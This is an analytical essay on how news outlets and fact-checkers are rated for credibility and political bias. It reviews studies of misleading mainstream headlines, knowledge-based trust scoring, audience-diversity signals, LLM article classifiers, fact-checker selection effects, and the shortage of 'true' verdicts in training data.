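According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the links studied received 2.7 billion views. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation got 0.3% of these views, and stories from low-credibility domains got 5.1%. Flagged stories were more harmful per view, but few people saw them. CIDRAP's *Study* reports that flagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while unflagged vaccine-sceptical stories lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

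The 46-fold gap is between flagged and unflagged stories, so it does not directly compare bad outlets with good ones. The view counts are more useful for that comparison, as is a passage quoted in VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* that attributes the harm "almost entirely" to unflagged stories from mainstream sites. The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story whose headline said that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID vaccination and that federal health officials were investigating the cause. It got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined. The article did say that the cause of death was uncertain, but many people saw only the headline.

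These are estimates of what people intended to do after reading headlines, and most are a model's predictions. Facebook was also reducing the distribution of stories that fact-checkers rated false, so the labels may be part of the reason flagged stories reached few people. Even so, only very large errors could reverse a 46-fold difference.

The study weakens the case for outlet scores, but it weakens the case for checking individual claims at least as much. Low-credibility domains had 17 times as many views as flagged stories, so a platform that used outlet ratings would have reached far more of the traffic than one that waited for fact-checkers' verdicts. Neither method would have caught the *Tribune* headline, because its publisher was reputable and its words were accurate. Catching it would require judging what a headline leads readers to believe, which is harder to do consistently than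 judging whether it is true. Allen suggests that platforms prioritize reviewing content from the accounts with the most followers, which would at least direct attention to outlets like H.

Readers can also use accurate stories in misleading ways. Goel, Green and colleagues, in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, give the example of a *Washington Post* headline, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". The headline was true, as one would expect if vaccines work and most people have had them. If 80% of people are vaccinated and an unvaccinated person is three times as likely to die, 57% of the deaths will be among the vaccinated. But people who shared anti-vaccine articles from unreliable sites also shared this story disproportionately often.

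Goel and colleagues used tweets from a panel of more than 1.6 million American Twitter users between May 2018 and November 2021 to identify mainstream articles that were especially likely to be shared by users who also shared fake news. They compared these with other articles from the same outlets. Software reduced the texts to short statements of who did what to whom, such as "vaccine kill people", and counted how many also appeared in fake news or in claims that fact-checkers had rated false. The articles popular with sharers of fake news contained an average of 0.94 matching statements, compared with 0.58 for the others. After the researchers adjusted for the partisanship of the audience, the odds that an article contained one were still about 1.24 times as high.

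This is a modest difference, and the measure is crude. The researchers treat the 0.58 as background noise from language that all news reports share. Their list of "potentially misleading narratives" includes "russian hack dnc", although Russian hackers did steal emails from the Democratic National Committee. The researchers say that the narratives are not true or false by construction, so a match shows that an article covers the same subject as fake news, not that it misleads anyone. The study is better evidence that people who share fake news choose particular mainstream stories than that those stories are at fault. Lowering the *Post*'s rating because of who shared its articles would be unreasonable, and no rating of the *Post* could stop those people from sharing them.

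### New outlets, shared lists and professional norms

Only 2% of the domains in Broniatowski and colleagues' data had ratings, though those domains carried much of the traffic. Many non-Western news sites were unrated, especially African ones. Links in posts about the conspiracy theory that 5G phone networks cause COVID-19 most often led to unrated sources, including podcasts and other social networks. Outlet ratings therefore helped little on a subject where people particularly needed them.

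Treating an unrated site as unknown rather than bad is fair if the ratings only serve to demote the worst sites. If a search engine promotes highly rated sites, however, a new site will rank below them whatever it publishes, and will struggle to attract the readers who might persuade a rating company to look at it. Rating companies could reduce the problem by letting small sites apply for review, but a site with ten articles would still have little record to judge.

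Raters may also rely on one another. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* uses a list of low-credibility sites called Iffy+, which combines lists from BuzzFeed, FactCheck.org, PolitiFact, Wikipedia and Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. If one study uses Iffy+ and another uses Media Bias/Fact Check, their results may agree partly because they share some of the same ratings. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2020) built a list of 570 low-credibility sources from four earlier papers. It included a source if any one of the four had put it in certain categories, so a single mistaken entry is enough to get a site listed as low-credibility.

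Pooling lists is useful because each rater covers sites that the others miss. Raters who worked independently would agree if they were all correct, but they can also agree because they share a lean, as Uscinski argues about fact-checkers. Users of a pooled list need to know who first rated each site and why, so that they can count a copied judgement only once. The experts interviewed for *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) doubted that anyone could settle such ratings for good, and the paper concludes that there is "no objective map" for classifying sources.

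The standards themselves may favour established institutions. Goel and colleagues observe that researchers classify sources largely by whether they follow the procedures and norms of mainstream journalism, as well as by their reputation for accuracy. An anonymous blogger might never publish anything false, but mix news with opinion, have no corrections policy and not say who owns or runs the site. On NewsGuard's criteria the blog would score 57.5 out of 100, low enough for the company to advise caution. A professional newsroom that failed on both false content and responsible reporting but passed everything else would still score 60.

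Supporters of these standards can answer that readers don't know the blogger is accurate. Readers see only an anonymous site that publishes no corrections, and such sites may well be less accurate on average. The blogger could also gain points easily by adding a name and a corrections page. This is a good answer for an ordinary hobbyist, but a poor one for a dissident who would be in danger if she signed her work. It also assumes that professional norms are associated with accuracy among small and unusual sites, as they are among newspapers, and ratings that give points for the norms cannot be used to test that assumption.

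### Scoring sites by the facts they contain

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), a paper by researchers at Google, proposes scoring a web source by the accuracy of the simple facts it states, without human ratings of outlets. Each fact has three parts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The paper defines a source's accuracy as the probability that the value it gives for a fact is correct.

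The system does not know at the start which facts are true or which sources are accurate, so it works out both together. It can begin by assuming that every source is 80% accurate. It then treats each page as a vote, with more accurate pages counting for more. If a page's accuracy is A and there are n possible wrong answers, the page multiplies the odds of its own answer, relative to any other, by:

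nA / (1 − A)

With A at 0.8 and n at 10, the paper's usual settings, each vote multiplies the odds by 40. If four pages list Obama's nationality as American and two list it as Kenyan, the odds are 1,600 to 1 (40 × 40) in favor of American. The system then resets each page's accuracy to the average probability of the facts on it, which lowers the accuracy of the two pages that list him as Kenyan, and repeats the process with the new values.

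The software that extracts facts from pages makes mistakes far more often than the pages themselves do. In an example from Dong and colleagues, five extraction programs read eight pages and produce 12 votes for "USA" and 12 for "Kenya", although only two of the pages contain the Kenyan claim. Their method therefore also estimates each extractor's reliability, so that a page does not lose trust because a program misread it.

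The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. To test it, they examined 100 randomly chosen sites that had scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 ranked highly on PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on the links to it. By contrast, 14 of 15 popular gossip sites were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. This result is attractive for small outlets because the method can score them highly for accuracy even if few people link to them.

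Most of the sites that failed the check failed because their facts were trivial. A website about Hindi films, for example, can get a high score by repeatedly stating that the films are in Hindi. A few had facts irrelevant to the site's main subject. The same weakness would be serious for news. A site could score well by giving every politician's birthplace correctly while lying about vaccines, because the disputed claims in news are usually about causes, motives and predictions, which do not fit into three-part facts. The method also scored only 5.6 million of the 26 million websites in the data, about a fifth.

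Copying is another problem, similar to the one with shared lists. If two more sites copied the Kenyan claim, the vote would be tied at four to four. Dong and colleagues knew they needed to detect copies, but nobody had yet managed to do this for billions of pages.

### Scoring sites by who reads them

Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2020), in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, suggest looking at a site's readers instead of its content. They used NewsGuard's scores for 3,765 sites and the browsing histories of 6,890 Americans who had placed themselves on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. They measured the diversity of a site's audience as the variance of its visitors' positions, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Nieman Lab's *How can you judge the quality of a news outlet?* (2022) illustrates this with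 two sites that each have five readers, placed on a ten-point scale. One site's readers are at 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10, and the other's are at 5, 5, 6, 5 and 6. Both average 5.4, but the variance is 8.24 for the first and 0.24 for the second.

Sites with more diverse audiences tended to have higher NewsGuard scores. The correlation was 0.38 after the researchers controlled for the audience's average position, while the correlation between a site's score and its number of visitors was 0.03. When they added audience diversity to a standard recommendation system, it suggested sites with higher scores and predicted which sites people visited nearly as well as before.

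But diversity is a much better signal for sites with mostly Republican visitors. Among these sites, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity went with a NewsGuard score 13.1 points higher. Among sites with mostly Democratic visitors, the figure was 2.8 points. When the researchers gave more weight to people who visited a site more often, it fell to 0.7, which could be chance. A ranking system that used diversity could therefore separate strong sites from weak ones fairly well on the right, but hardly at all on the left.

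The method still depends on raters' judgments. Bhadani and colleagues found no consistent difference in how often their system wrongly demoted trustworthy sites on either side. However, they used NewsGuard's scores to decide which sites were trustworthy, so the check could not reveal bias in the scores themselves. A good specialist site with a like-minded readership would be penalized under any such system, and an attacker could use fake accounts to give a bad site a diverse audience. The researchers think platforms could detect most of these accounts. They also suggest a more modest use, which is to help rating companies decide which unrated sites to examine next based on audience diversity.

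### Building a rating from individual articles

Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, rate an outlet by its articles, which could help with new sites that have no reputation. Their system does not use the site's name. A language model, Llama 3.3, classifies each article as factual, mixed or misleading, using evidence from a Google search. It also checks for propaganda, political bias and a deceptive title. Recent articles get more weight. An article from the same year as the site's latest one counts fully, one from the year before counts half, and one from nine years before counts a tenth. A decision tree (a series of yes-or-no tests) then turns the totals into a rating of low, medium or high credibility.

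On a collection of 300 sites and 25,141 articles, the system matched Media Bias/Fact Check's rating 88% of the time, and 83% when it didn't give recent articles extra weight. GPT-5.5, which rated up to five articles per site and took a majority vote, matched it 59% of the time. The new system got 92% right on 60 sites whose articles appeared after Llama 3.3's release, so the model was unlikely to have seen them. It therefore seems able to rate a site without knowing its reputation, although other outlets' reputations may still affect the evidence it finds through searches.

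Rating a site requires a reasonable number of articles, however. The researchers found no errors for sites with eight or more. One site, act.tv, had only five, four from 2016 and one from 2025. The 2025 article made up 71% of the weight, so the model's error on it moved the site from medium to high.

In another error, the system rated Fox News high, while Media Bias/Fact Check rates it low. The collection held only one Fox article, which was factual and neutral. Eldifrawi and colleagues reasonably count this as a mistake, because one article cannot represent a large broadcaster. But for a reader deciding whether to believe that article, the system's rating was right and the outlet's rating would have been misleading. The study's accuracy figures measure agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check about whole sites, so they do not show how well the system scores individual pages.

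A developer can combine the two levels by using the outlet's record as a starting estimate and revising it with a check of the article. Suppose the checker flags 75% of false articles and 15% of true ones, so that a flag multiplies the odds of falsehood by five. A flag would then raise the chance that an article is false from 20% to 56% for outlet L, and from 2% to 9% for outlet H. A platform that demoted articles above 50% would demote L's article and not H's, even if the two were word for word the same. If the platform ranked articles for human review by this chance multiplied by audience size, H's article would come first because H's audience is much larger.

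## Whom fact-checkers check and how they rule

A score that combines an outlet's record with a check of the article still depends on people's judgements of claims, so a slant in those judgements would also slant the score. The easiest way to look for a slant is to count published verdicts. Critics and researchers have done this repeatedly, and they disagree largely because they count different things.

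### The critics' tallies

In February 2011 the political scientist Eric Ostermeier, writing on the University of Minnesota blog Smart Politics, counted 511 statements that PolitiFact had rated over the previous 13 months. Of these, 191 came from current or former Republican officeholders and 179 from Democratic ones. PolitiFact had rated 39% of the Republican statements False or Pants on Fire, compared with 12% of the Democratic ones.

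This three-to-one ratio depends on which ratings count as false. The table below applies three cutoffs to Ostermeier's counts. "Barely True" was PolitiFact's name at the time for Mostly False.

| Ratings counted as false | Republican statements | Democratic statements | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| False and Pants on Fire | 39% | 12% | 3.2 |
| The same plus Barely True | 53% | 25% | 2.2 |
| The same plus Half True | 69% | 58% | 1.2 |

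PolitiFact rated almost the same share of each party's statements True, 15% for Republicans and 16% for Democrats. The parties differed most in the middle of the scale, where PolitiFact rated 60% of Democratic statements Half True or Mostly True, but only 32% of Republican ones. A developer who counts Half True as false will therefore get a much less lopsided dataset than one who counts it as true.

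Ostermeier assumed that PolitiFact's verdicts were fair and suspected bias in which statements it chose to check. He pointed out that Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress for almost the whole period, yet most of the falsehoods PolitiFact highlighted came from the party out of power. He also found a smaller gap among activists and commentators who had never held office (50% of conservative statements were rated Barely True or worse, against 41% of liberal ones), and suggested that any bias was aimed at Republican officeholders rather than at conservatives in general. But his percentages imply only 56 conservative and 29 liberal statements, too few to support that distinction.

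Later tallies found the same pattern. A centre at George Mason University counted 100 checks from Obama's second term, and Poynter reported that PolitiFact had rated 32% of the Republican claims False or worse, compared with 11% of the Democratic ones. *PARTISAN TILT* (2025), published by NewsBusters, a site that campaigns against what it considers liberal media bias, covers PolitiFact's rulings on politicians and officials from January to October 2025. PolitiFact rated 110 of 130 Republican statements (85%) Mostly False or worse, compared with 13 of 45 Democratic ones (29%).

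Donald Trump made many of the Republican statements rated on the false side, which include 50 of his 54 statements. Without him, 60 of the remaining 76 Republican statements (79%) still fall on the false side, so Trump alone does not explain the gap between the parties.

Bill Adair, PolitiFact's founder, complained to Poynter (2013) that the George Mason researchers had counted a small number of ratings over a few months and drawn their own conclusions. PolitiFact generally defends itself by saying that it follows the news. It says in its methodology that it tries to check both parties without keeping count, but more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make attention-getting or misleading statements.

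The idea that fact-checkers focus on the party in power fits the 2025 figures, when Republicans held the presidency and Congress and received about three-quarters of the checks. It fits 2010 badly, when Democrats held both and received slightly less than half. It also can't explain why a larger share of one party's checked statements are rated false, because it concerns only how many checks a party gets.

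Adair attributes this to a difference in how often the parties lie. NewsBusters reports that on a recent book tour he argued that much more of the lying comes from Republicans. In an October 2024 interview for Duke Sanford, the public policy school where he teaches, he said journalists were struggling with this asymmetry. He may be right, but the belief could also affect which statements fact-checkers choose. Adair told an interviewer in 2009 that PolitiFact checks a statement when its staff are curious about it or think it is wrong. Staff who expect more falsehoods from Republicans will probably find more Republican statements suspicious, and may pass over Democratic ones that deserve a check.

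In the same interview, Adair compared a politician's PolitiFact record to a baseball player's batting average. But a batting average counts every official at-bat, and a PolitiFact record includes only the statements PolitiFact chose to check.

### Members of Congress, including the ones nobody checked

The tallies leave out every politician who was never checked. *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) counts the PolitiFact checks each member of Congress received in each year from 2018 to 2021, including years with none. The 2,170 member-years averaged 0.38 checks each.

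A linear regression estimated how many more checks a Republican member of Congress received than a similar Democrat. It adjusted for leadership, mentions in Associated Press stories, Facebook followers and posts, years in Congress, and whether PolitiFact had an office in the member's state. It also adjusted for how toxic the member's posts were and how often the member linked to low-quality news sites.

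Republicans received 0.033 more checks a year, or about one extra check every 30 years. The 95% interval ran from −0.094 to 0.160, so the difference could easily be chance. Adjusting for differences between states and between years barely changed the estimate, and other statistical models gave similar results.

Fame mattered far more. Leaders received about two extra checks a year (1.945, interval 1.030 to 2.860). Greene and colleagues defined leaders as those who held the main party posts in each chamber or had run for president in 2016 or 2020. More news coverage was also associated with more checks. A fifth of members received 90% of all checks, while most received none. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who had run for president twice, received more checks than all the members from 22 states combined.

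This is good evidence against the charge that PolitiFact targets Republicans in Congress because they are Republicans. But the interval is wide for such rare events. Its upper end, 0.160, is about 42% of the average number of checks, so the study does not rule out a moderate tilt against Republicans. It also does not rule out a smaller tilt against Democrats.

The study also leaves out presidents, who attract much of the attention and most of the complaints. Trump was in office for three of the study's four years. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* reports that another organisation, the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, published 78 checks in Joe Biden's first 100 days and substantially more in Trump's, with the same team and selection procedure. The difference may be because Trump made more doubtful statements, but a study of Congress cannot test that explanation.

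The adjustment for low-quality links is also open to dispute because it relies on contested ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. If these ratings were too harsh on conservative sites, Republican members would seem to share worse material than they do, and the regression would attribute any extra checks to the links instead of the party. This probably didn't happen on a large scale, since Greene and colleagues also found little difference between the parties before any adjustment, and the most-checked members were Democrats.

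Greene and colleagues conclude that PolitiFact's selection is unlikely to create partisan bias in measures built from its fact-checks. This goes further than their evidence supports, because they counted checks without looking at the verdicts. A fact-checker can check the same number of statements from two parties but choose very different statements from each. In the example below, each party makes 200 false claims and 800 true ones.

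| | False claims checked | True claims checked | Total checks | False share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 40 | 20 | 60 | 67% |
| Party B | 20 | 40 | 60 | 33% |

Counting the checks would reveal no bias here, but a classifier trained on the verdicts would learn that Party A is twice as likely to be wrong. Ostermeier's sample was similar, with nearly equal numbers of checks for the two parties but very different verdicts.

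### Fact-checkers that belong to news outlets

Louis-Sidois looked at which statements fact-checkers choose to check and who made them. He collected the articles that the six main general-interest French fact-checkers had published up to July 2021 and identified the political side of each person or organisation they checked. All six promise to be non-partisan, but each is attached to a media outlet.

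Louis-Sidois found that fact-checkers were less likely to check people on their outlet's side of politics. When they did, they were more likely to choose statements that they then rated correct. Fact-checkers with connections to the government checked the ruling party less often, and the political differences between fact-checkers grew before elections. The same analysis of American fact-checkers gave similar results.

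Picking an ally's correct statements is the kind of selection that produces the table above. It doesn't require a single wrong verdict.

Fact-checkers can check one side more than the other without deliberate favouritism. *Misinformation and the Evolution of Fact-Checking in French Media* (Lauritzen, 2024) describes how French fact-checkers find their claims. CheckNews, which belongs to the left-leaning daily *Libération*, answers questions from the newspaper's readers. Those readers probably doubt right-wing politicians more often, though they may also want to know whether an encouraging statistic from their own side is right. AFP Factuel and Fake Off look for claims that are spreading widely, while *Le Monde*'s Les Décodeurs sticks to claims it can check against figures.

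Combining the French fact-checkers' articles would not necessarily produce a balanced training set. By Lauritzen's counts, seven French fact-checking sites published 2,034 articles in 2023, and 868 of them (about 43%) came from CheckNews, which answers questions from one newspaper's readers. A model trained on all the articles would get nearly half its examples from those readers' questions.

Comparing fact-checkers shows that they can't all be neutral, but it doesn't show which ones are. If one checker rates 40% of the left-wing statements it checks as correct and another rates 25% as correct, the fair figure could be 40%, 25% or some other number. The size of the difference also matters, because a statistically significant difference can still be too small to do much harm in a training set.

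Louis-Sidois's findings are compatible with those of Greene and colleagues. PolitiFact may check similar members of Congress about equally often, whatever their party, while fact-checkers still differ in which statements they choose. Greene and colleagues studied only PolitiFact, so they could not compare fact-checkers. Louis-Sidois compared several, but could not tell how far each one was from a neutral standard. His result about correct statements matters more to a developer, because the mix of true and false examples affects what a model learns about each side.

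Studies of verdicts have the same problem, because a difference between parties' chances of getting a given verdict would not be enough to show bias. Fernández-Roldán, Elías and colleagues (2023), in *Can we detect bias in political fact-checking?*, estimated those chances for each party from 313 checks by the Spanish fact-checker Newtral, and also interviewed Newtral's journalists. According to Altuncu and colleagues, Fernández-Roldán's team attributed the results to journalists applying flexible rules and not to systematic bias.

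A record of the claims that fact-checkers considered but dropped would help researchers study selection. Greene and colleagues recommend that PolitiFact keep one, and that it also check a random sample of members of Congress. For *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, Cage, Gallo and colleagues (2025) worked with Agence France-Presse (AFP), the world's largest fact-checking organisation, to log the stories its fact-checkers proposed at daily editorial meetings over 18 months. AFP checked some of these stories and left similar ones unchecked. Cage and colleagues used the log to study how fact-checks affect the spread of false news, but it could also be used to compare the politics of the checked and unchecked stories.

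### Who and what the false statements are about

Researchers can also count statements by the politicians they mention. In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) collected 35,014 statements rated between 2008 and 2023 by PolitiFact and Snopes, an older fact-checking site known for examining rumours. They searched the statements for the names of 3,703 Republican and Democratic politicians, and 27% mentioned at least one.

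Chuai and colleagues found that false statements were 88.1% more likely than true ones to mention Democrats, and 26.5% less likely to mention Republicans. These figures do not necessarily contradict the critics' complaint, because the study counts who is named, not who is speaking. For example, it includes the false statement that John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, rigged polls by oversampling Democrats. This counts as a mention of Democrats, although it is an accusation against them. False statements mentioning politicians were also more likely than true ones to favour Republicans, which fits this explanation.

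Like the critics' tallies, this result shows that fact-checkers publish more "false" verdicts on the Republican side of arguments. Neither shows why. Chuai and colleagues counted Half True and Snopes's "mixture" as false, but got similar results when they left out statements with mixed ratings.

Mentions of politicians in false statements peaked in the months before elections, which is also when Louis-Sidois found larger differences between French fact-checkers. A dataset collected during an election season may therefore be more partisan than one collected at another time.

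How easy a claim is to disprove also affects whether anyone checks it. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) reports that fact-checkers covered every story about supposedly improbable results in an American election, but relatively few of the stories about voter suppression, which often relied on someone's experience at a polling station. Reporters can check a claim about vote totals against official records, but there may be no record of a voter being turned away.

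Choosing the most checkable stories is a reasonable way to use a reporter's time, but it can produce a political imbalance. In recent American elections, claims of rigged results have come mainly from the right and complaints of voter suppression mainly from the left. Because the claims of rigging are easier to check, a fact-checker who chose stories on that basis alone would check more of the right's claims.

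### Reading bias from the wording

A team from the University of Washington and Carnegie Mellon University looked for bias in how about 10,000 PolitiFact articles were written, for a report that Poynter described in 2018. They removed quotations and obvious party words, then tested whether software could identify which party an article was about from the remaining text. It was right 58% of the time. Always guessing "Republican" would have been about as accurate, because PolitiFact had published about 1.4 times as many articles on Republicans as on Democrats.

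The researchers reported no systematic difference in how PolitiFact treated the parties. One of them, Noah Smith, added that this could mean either that no difference existed or that their tools weren't powerful enough to detect it. The work was part of a grant to PolitiFact for improving trust in fact-checking, and PolitiFact passed the report to its owner, Poynter. Aaron Sharockman, PolitiFact's executive director, was pleased with the result but warned against giving it too much weight. He was right to, because a writer can explain an unfair verdict in neutral language.

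Singh, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different tool. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, about 36,000 articles from three American and three Indian organisations. For each politician or party in an article, the model decided whether the text helped their image, harmed it or was balanced. An organisation's score for a politician is:

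(positive articles − negative articles) / all articles mentioning the politician

On a scale where zero is neutral, the overall scores were −0.10 for PolitiFact, −0.12 for Check Your Fact and −0.28 for Snopes. Trump scored −0.48 at PolitiFact and Check Your Fact and −0.61 at Snopes. All three were several times as negative about Republicans as about Democrats, with a ratio of about four at PolitiFact and six at Check Your Fact. The conservative *Daily Caller* founded Check Your Fact, so its ratio is hard to attribute to a liberal newsroom.

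Singh and colleagues define a neutral organisation as one that praises and criticises politicians equally, but an accurate article about a politician's false claim will usually harm the politician's image. If a fact-checker examined 100 of a senator's statements and correctly found 60 false and 40 true, the senator would score about −0.2. The score therefore can't separate a fact-checker's bias from differences in how often politicians say false things. Human reviewers agreed with about 90% of GPT-3.5's judgements of how an article portrayed someone, but this only shows that the model measured tone fairly well.

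Comparing organisations' scores for the same politician is more useful. Rahul Gandhi, an Indian opposition leader, scored −0.07 at Boom, −0.28 at Alt News and −0.66 at OpIndia. Gandhi's honesty was the same for all three, so the differences must come from which stories they chose or how they covered them. Singh and colleagues found that organisations in the same country mostly wrote about the same politicians, but often about different stories.

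In a third attempt, Altuncu and colleagues used a pre-trained classifier based on BERT, an early language model, to estimate the political leaning of the 39 fact-checking organisations in the FACTors dataset from their text. They included these leanings in a trial credibility score for each organisation. Developers could use such scores to weight the organisations' verdicts, which would improve on a simple majority vote if the leanings were right.

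Wording is a poor guide to a fact-checker's political leaning, however. A fact-check has to repeat the claim it examines, so a classifier could mistake an organisation that debunks many stories about "illegal aliens" for a right-wing publication. An organisation that writes mostly about climate science may likewise look left-wing, because left-wing outlets write more about climate. The organisations in FACTors also work in different countries, where the same words can have different political associations. A developer who lowered an organisation's credibility score because of a misclassified leaning would discount accurate verdicts.

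### The shortage of "true" verdicts

Whatever their politics, fact-checkers publish far more unfavorable verdicts than favorable ones. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a 2023 count by Lee and colleagues in which True and Mostly True verdicts made up 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's. Wack and Warren put the share of true verdicts across the FACTors dataset at 8.0%. The share at Wisconsin Watch, an American newsroom, is 73.7%, so the shortage elsewhere is an editorial choice and not a necessary feature of fact-checking.

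PolitiFact used to give a larger share of True and Mostly True ratings. In Ostermeier's sample from 2010 and early 2011, 37% of the two parties' statements received one of them. That sample covers only officeholders, while Lee and colleagues counted articles of every kind from 2016 onwards, including those on viral posts. PolitiFact's work for Meta, which concentrated on clearly false claims, probably explains part of the drop.

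The public doubts many true claims. Wack and Warren studied how Grok, the AI assistant on X (formerly Twitter), answers users who ask whether a post is accurate. They took a 10% random sample of these requests from January and February 2026, 47,899 in all, and used another AI model to sort Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. Excluding replies and deleted posts, Grok rated 19,042 posts either true or false, and 51.4% of those were rated true. With mixed and declined answers included, 40% were rated true and 38% false.

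These verdicts are Grok's opinions, and some are wrong. When Wack and Warren gave a sample of the posts to Perplexity, a rival AI search service, its verdicts matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Using Perplexity's verdicts as the standard, they estimated that 50.2% of the posts were true, so Grok's mistaken "true" and "false" verdicts roughly cancelled out. Some users were mocking the poster instead of asking sincerely, but excluding their requests raised the true share only slightly, to 53.2%. Only a very large error would bring the figure near PolitiFact's 11%.

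X's Community Notes tilt even more towards falsehood. Contributors can write a note saying that a post is not misleading, but X's rules prevent it from appearing under the post. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in this study. X includes these notes in its public data, but a developer who collected only the notes that X displays would get no confirmations.

A model trained on such lopsided data overestimates the chance that a claim is false. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on PolitiFact's mix, with 11% of claims labelled true and the rest false, then uses it on posts, half of which are true. A well-trained classifier starts from the proportions in its training data and adjusts them for each claim's wording. The table compares its estimate of the chance that a claim is false with the correct figure for the posts.

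| The claim's wording | Classifier's estimate | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common in true and false claims | 89% | 50% |
| Four times as common in true claims | 67% | 20% |
| Ten times as common in true claims | 45% | 9% |

With a cutoff of 50%, the classifier would call a claim false unless its wording was more than eight times as common in true claims as in false ones. The developer might not notice, because a program that called everything false would be right 89% of the time on a test set with the same mix of true and false claims. That program would be right half the time on the posts.

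A developer who knows that half the posts are true can easily correct for the imbalance in the labels by dividing the classifier's odds of falsehood by about eight, or by giving the true examples more weight in training. This works only if the true claims that fact-checkers publish resemble true claims in general. But fact-checkers mostly publish true claims that somebody found surprising, so the classifier may still have had little training on ordinary accurate ones.

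Developers can add true examples from sources other than fact-checkers, as researchers already do. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) describes an experiment that needed equal numbers of true and false political headlines. All the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, but only 38% of the true ones did, and the rest came from Reuters and the Associated Press. This is sensible for an experiment on people reading headlines. In a training set, though, it could teach a classifier to recognise the style of a news agency instead of the truth, and an accurate post by an ordinary user would then look false.

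The shortage of true examples is also worse for Republicans. From June to October 2025, by NewsBusters' count, PolitiFact rated 12 Democratic statements True or Mostly True and only four Republican ones. It gave Trump neither rating in the first ten months of the year, so a classifier trained on those verdicts would have no examples of him saying something accurate, and giving true examples more weight would not fix that.

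## Comparing fact-checkers with each other and with politically balanced crowds

A lopsided count of verdicts could be due to the politicians or to the people judging them. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by having several people judge the same claim, since its accuracy is then the same for all of them. They have compared fact-checkers with one another and with the average ratings of balanced crowds, which are groups of lay raters with equal numbers from each political side.

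### What agreement can show

If two fact-checkers independently give a claim the same verdict, the verdict probably doesn't depend much on who checked it. Statisticians call this reliability. As Uscinski pointed out, a reliable verdict may still be slanted if both fact-checkers lean the same way.

Suppose that three independent things affect a rating: the accuracy of the article, a political lean that all fact-checkers share, and the individual fact-checker's own error. The correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings is 0 if the ratings are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. In this example it equals:

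(variation from accuracy + variation from the shared lean) / total variation

The correlation between fact-checkers' ratings would be 0.62 if accuracy produced 62% of the variation and individual error the other 38%. It would also be 0.62 if accuracy produced only 40%, a shared lean 22% and individual error 38%. Adding more articles, or more fact-checkers with the same lean, would not help tell these cases apart.

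If two competent fact-checkers often rate the same claims differently, whatever the cause, a developer who stores only one of their ratings is treating a judgement call as a fact.

### Few claims get two verdicts

Fact-checking organisations seldom check the same claims. Altuncu and colleagues found that only 2,977 of the 113,762 distinct claims in the FACTors dataset (2.6%) had been checked by more than one organisation. They matched claims with software, which will have missed some matches, but other researchers have also found little overlap.

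Altuncu and colleagues summarise two studies that compare fact-checkers. Lim (2018) compared 1,503 checks by PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, and Lelo (2023) compared 600 checks by five Brazilian organisations during the 2022 presidential election. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), the largest comparison of two organisations, matched 11,639 Snopes articles against 10,710 from PolitiFact.

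| Study | Overlapping checks | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lim: PolitiFact and the Fact Checker | 77 | 49 (64%) |
| Lee and colleagues: Snopes and PolitiFact | 749 | 521 (70%) |
| Lelo: five Brazilian organisations | 142 | 97 (68%) |

How often two organisations check the same statements depends on how they work. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, by Markowitz and colleagues, examined 513 statements that Donald Trump made as president and that PolitiFact rated Half True or worse, and found 77.4% of them in the *Post*'s database. This overlap is unusually high, but the *Post* was trying to log every false or misleading thing Trump said and had collected 30,573 statements. In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks of Trump, FactCheck.org had covered 21 of the statements and Snopes had covered eight.

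Low overlap between the claims that fact-checkers choose is not in itself a sign of bias, because a newsroom gains little by repeating a rival's work. But it limits what can be inferred when they agree. Claims checked by two organisations are probably more prominent than the rest, and often more blatantly false, so agreement on them is weak evidence about the great majority of claims, for which a dataset holds only one organisation's verdict.

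### How often the verdicts match

Lee and colleagues read the 228 Snopes ratings that differed from PolitiFact's and concluded that only one was a real contradiction. They attributed 98 to differences between the rating systems, since Snopes has labels such as "Miscaptioned" and "Scam" that PolitiFact lacks. In another 59, the two organisations had focused on different parts of the story, and in 57 the claims were similar but not the same. Timing explained most of the rest.

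One of the 59 was about a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes and PolitiFact both reported that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because the budgets for lawmakers' offices had gone up.

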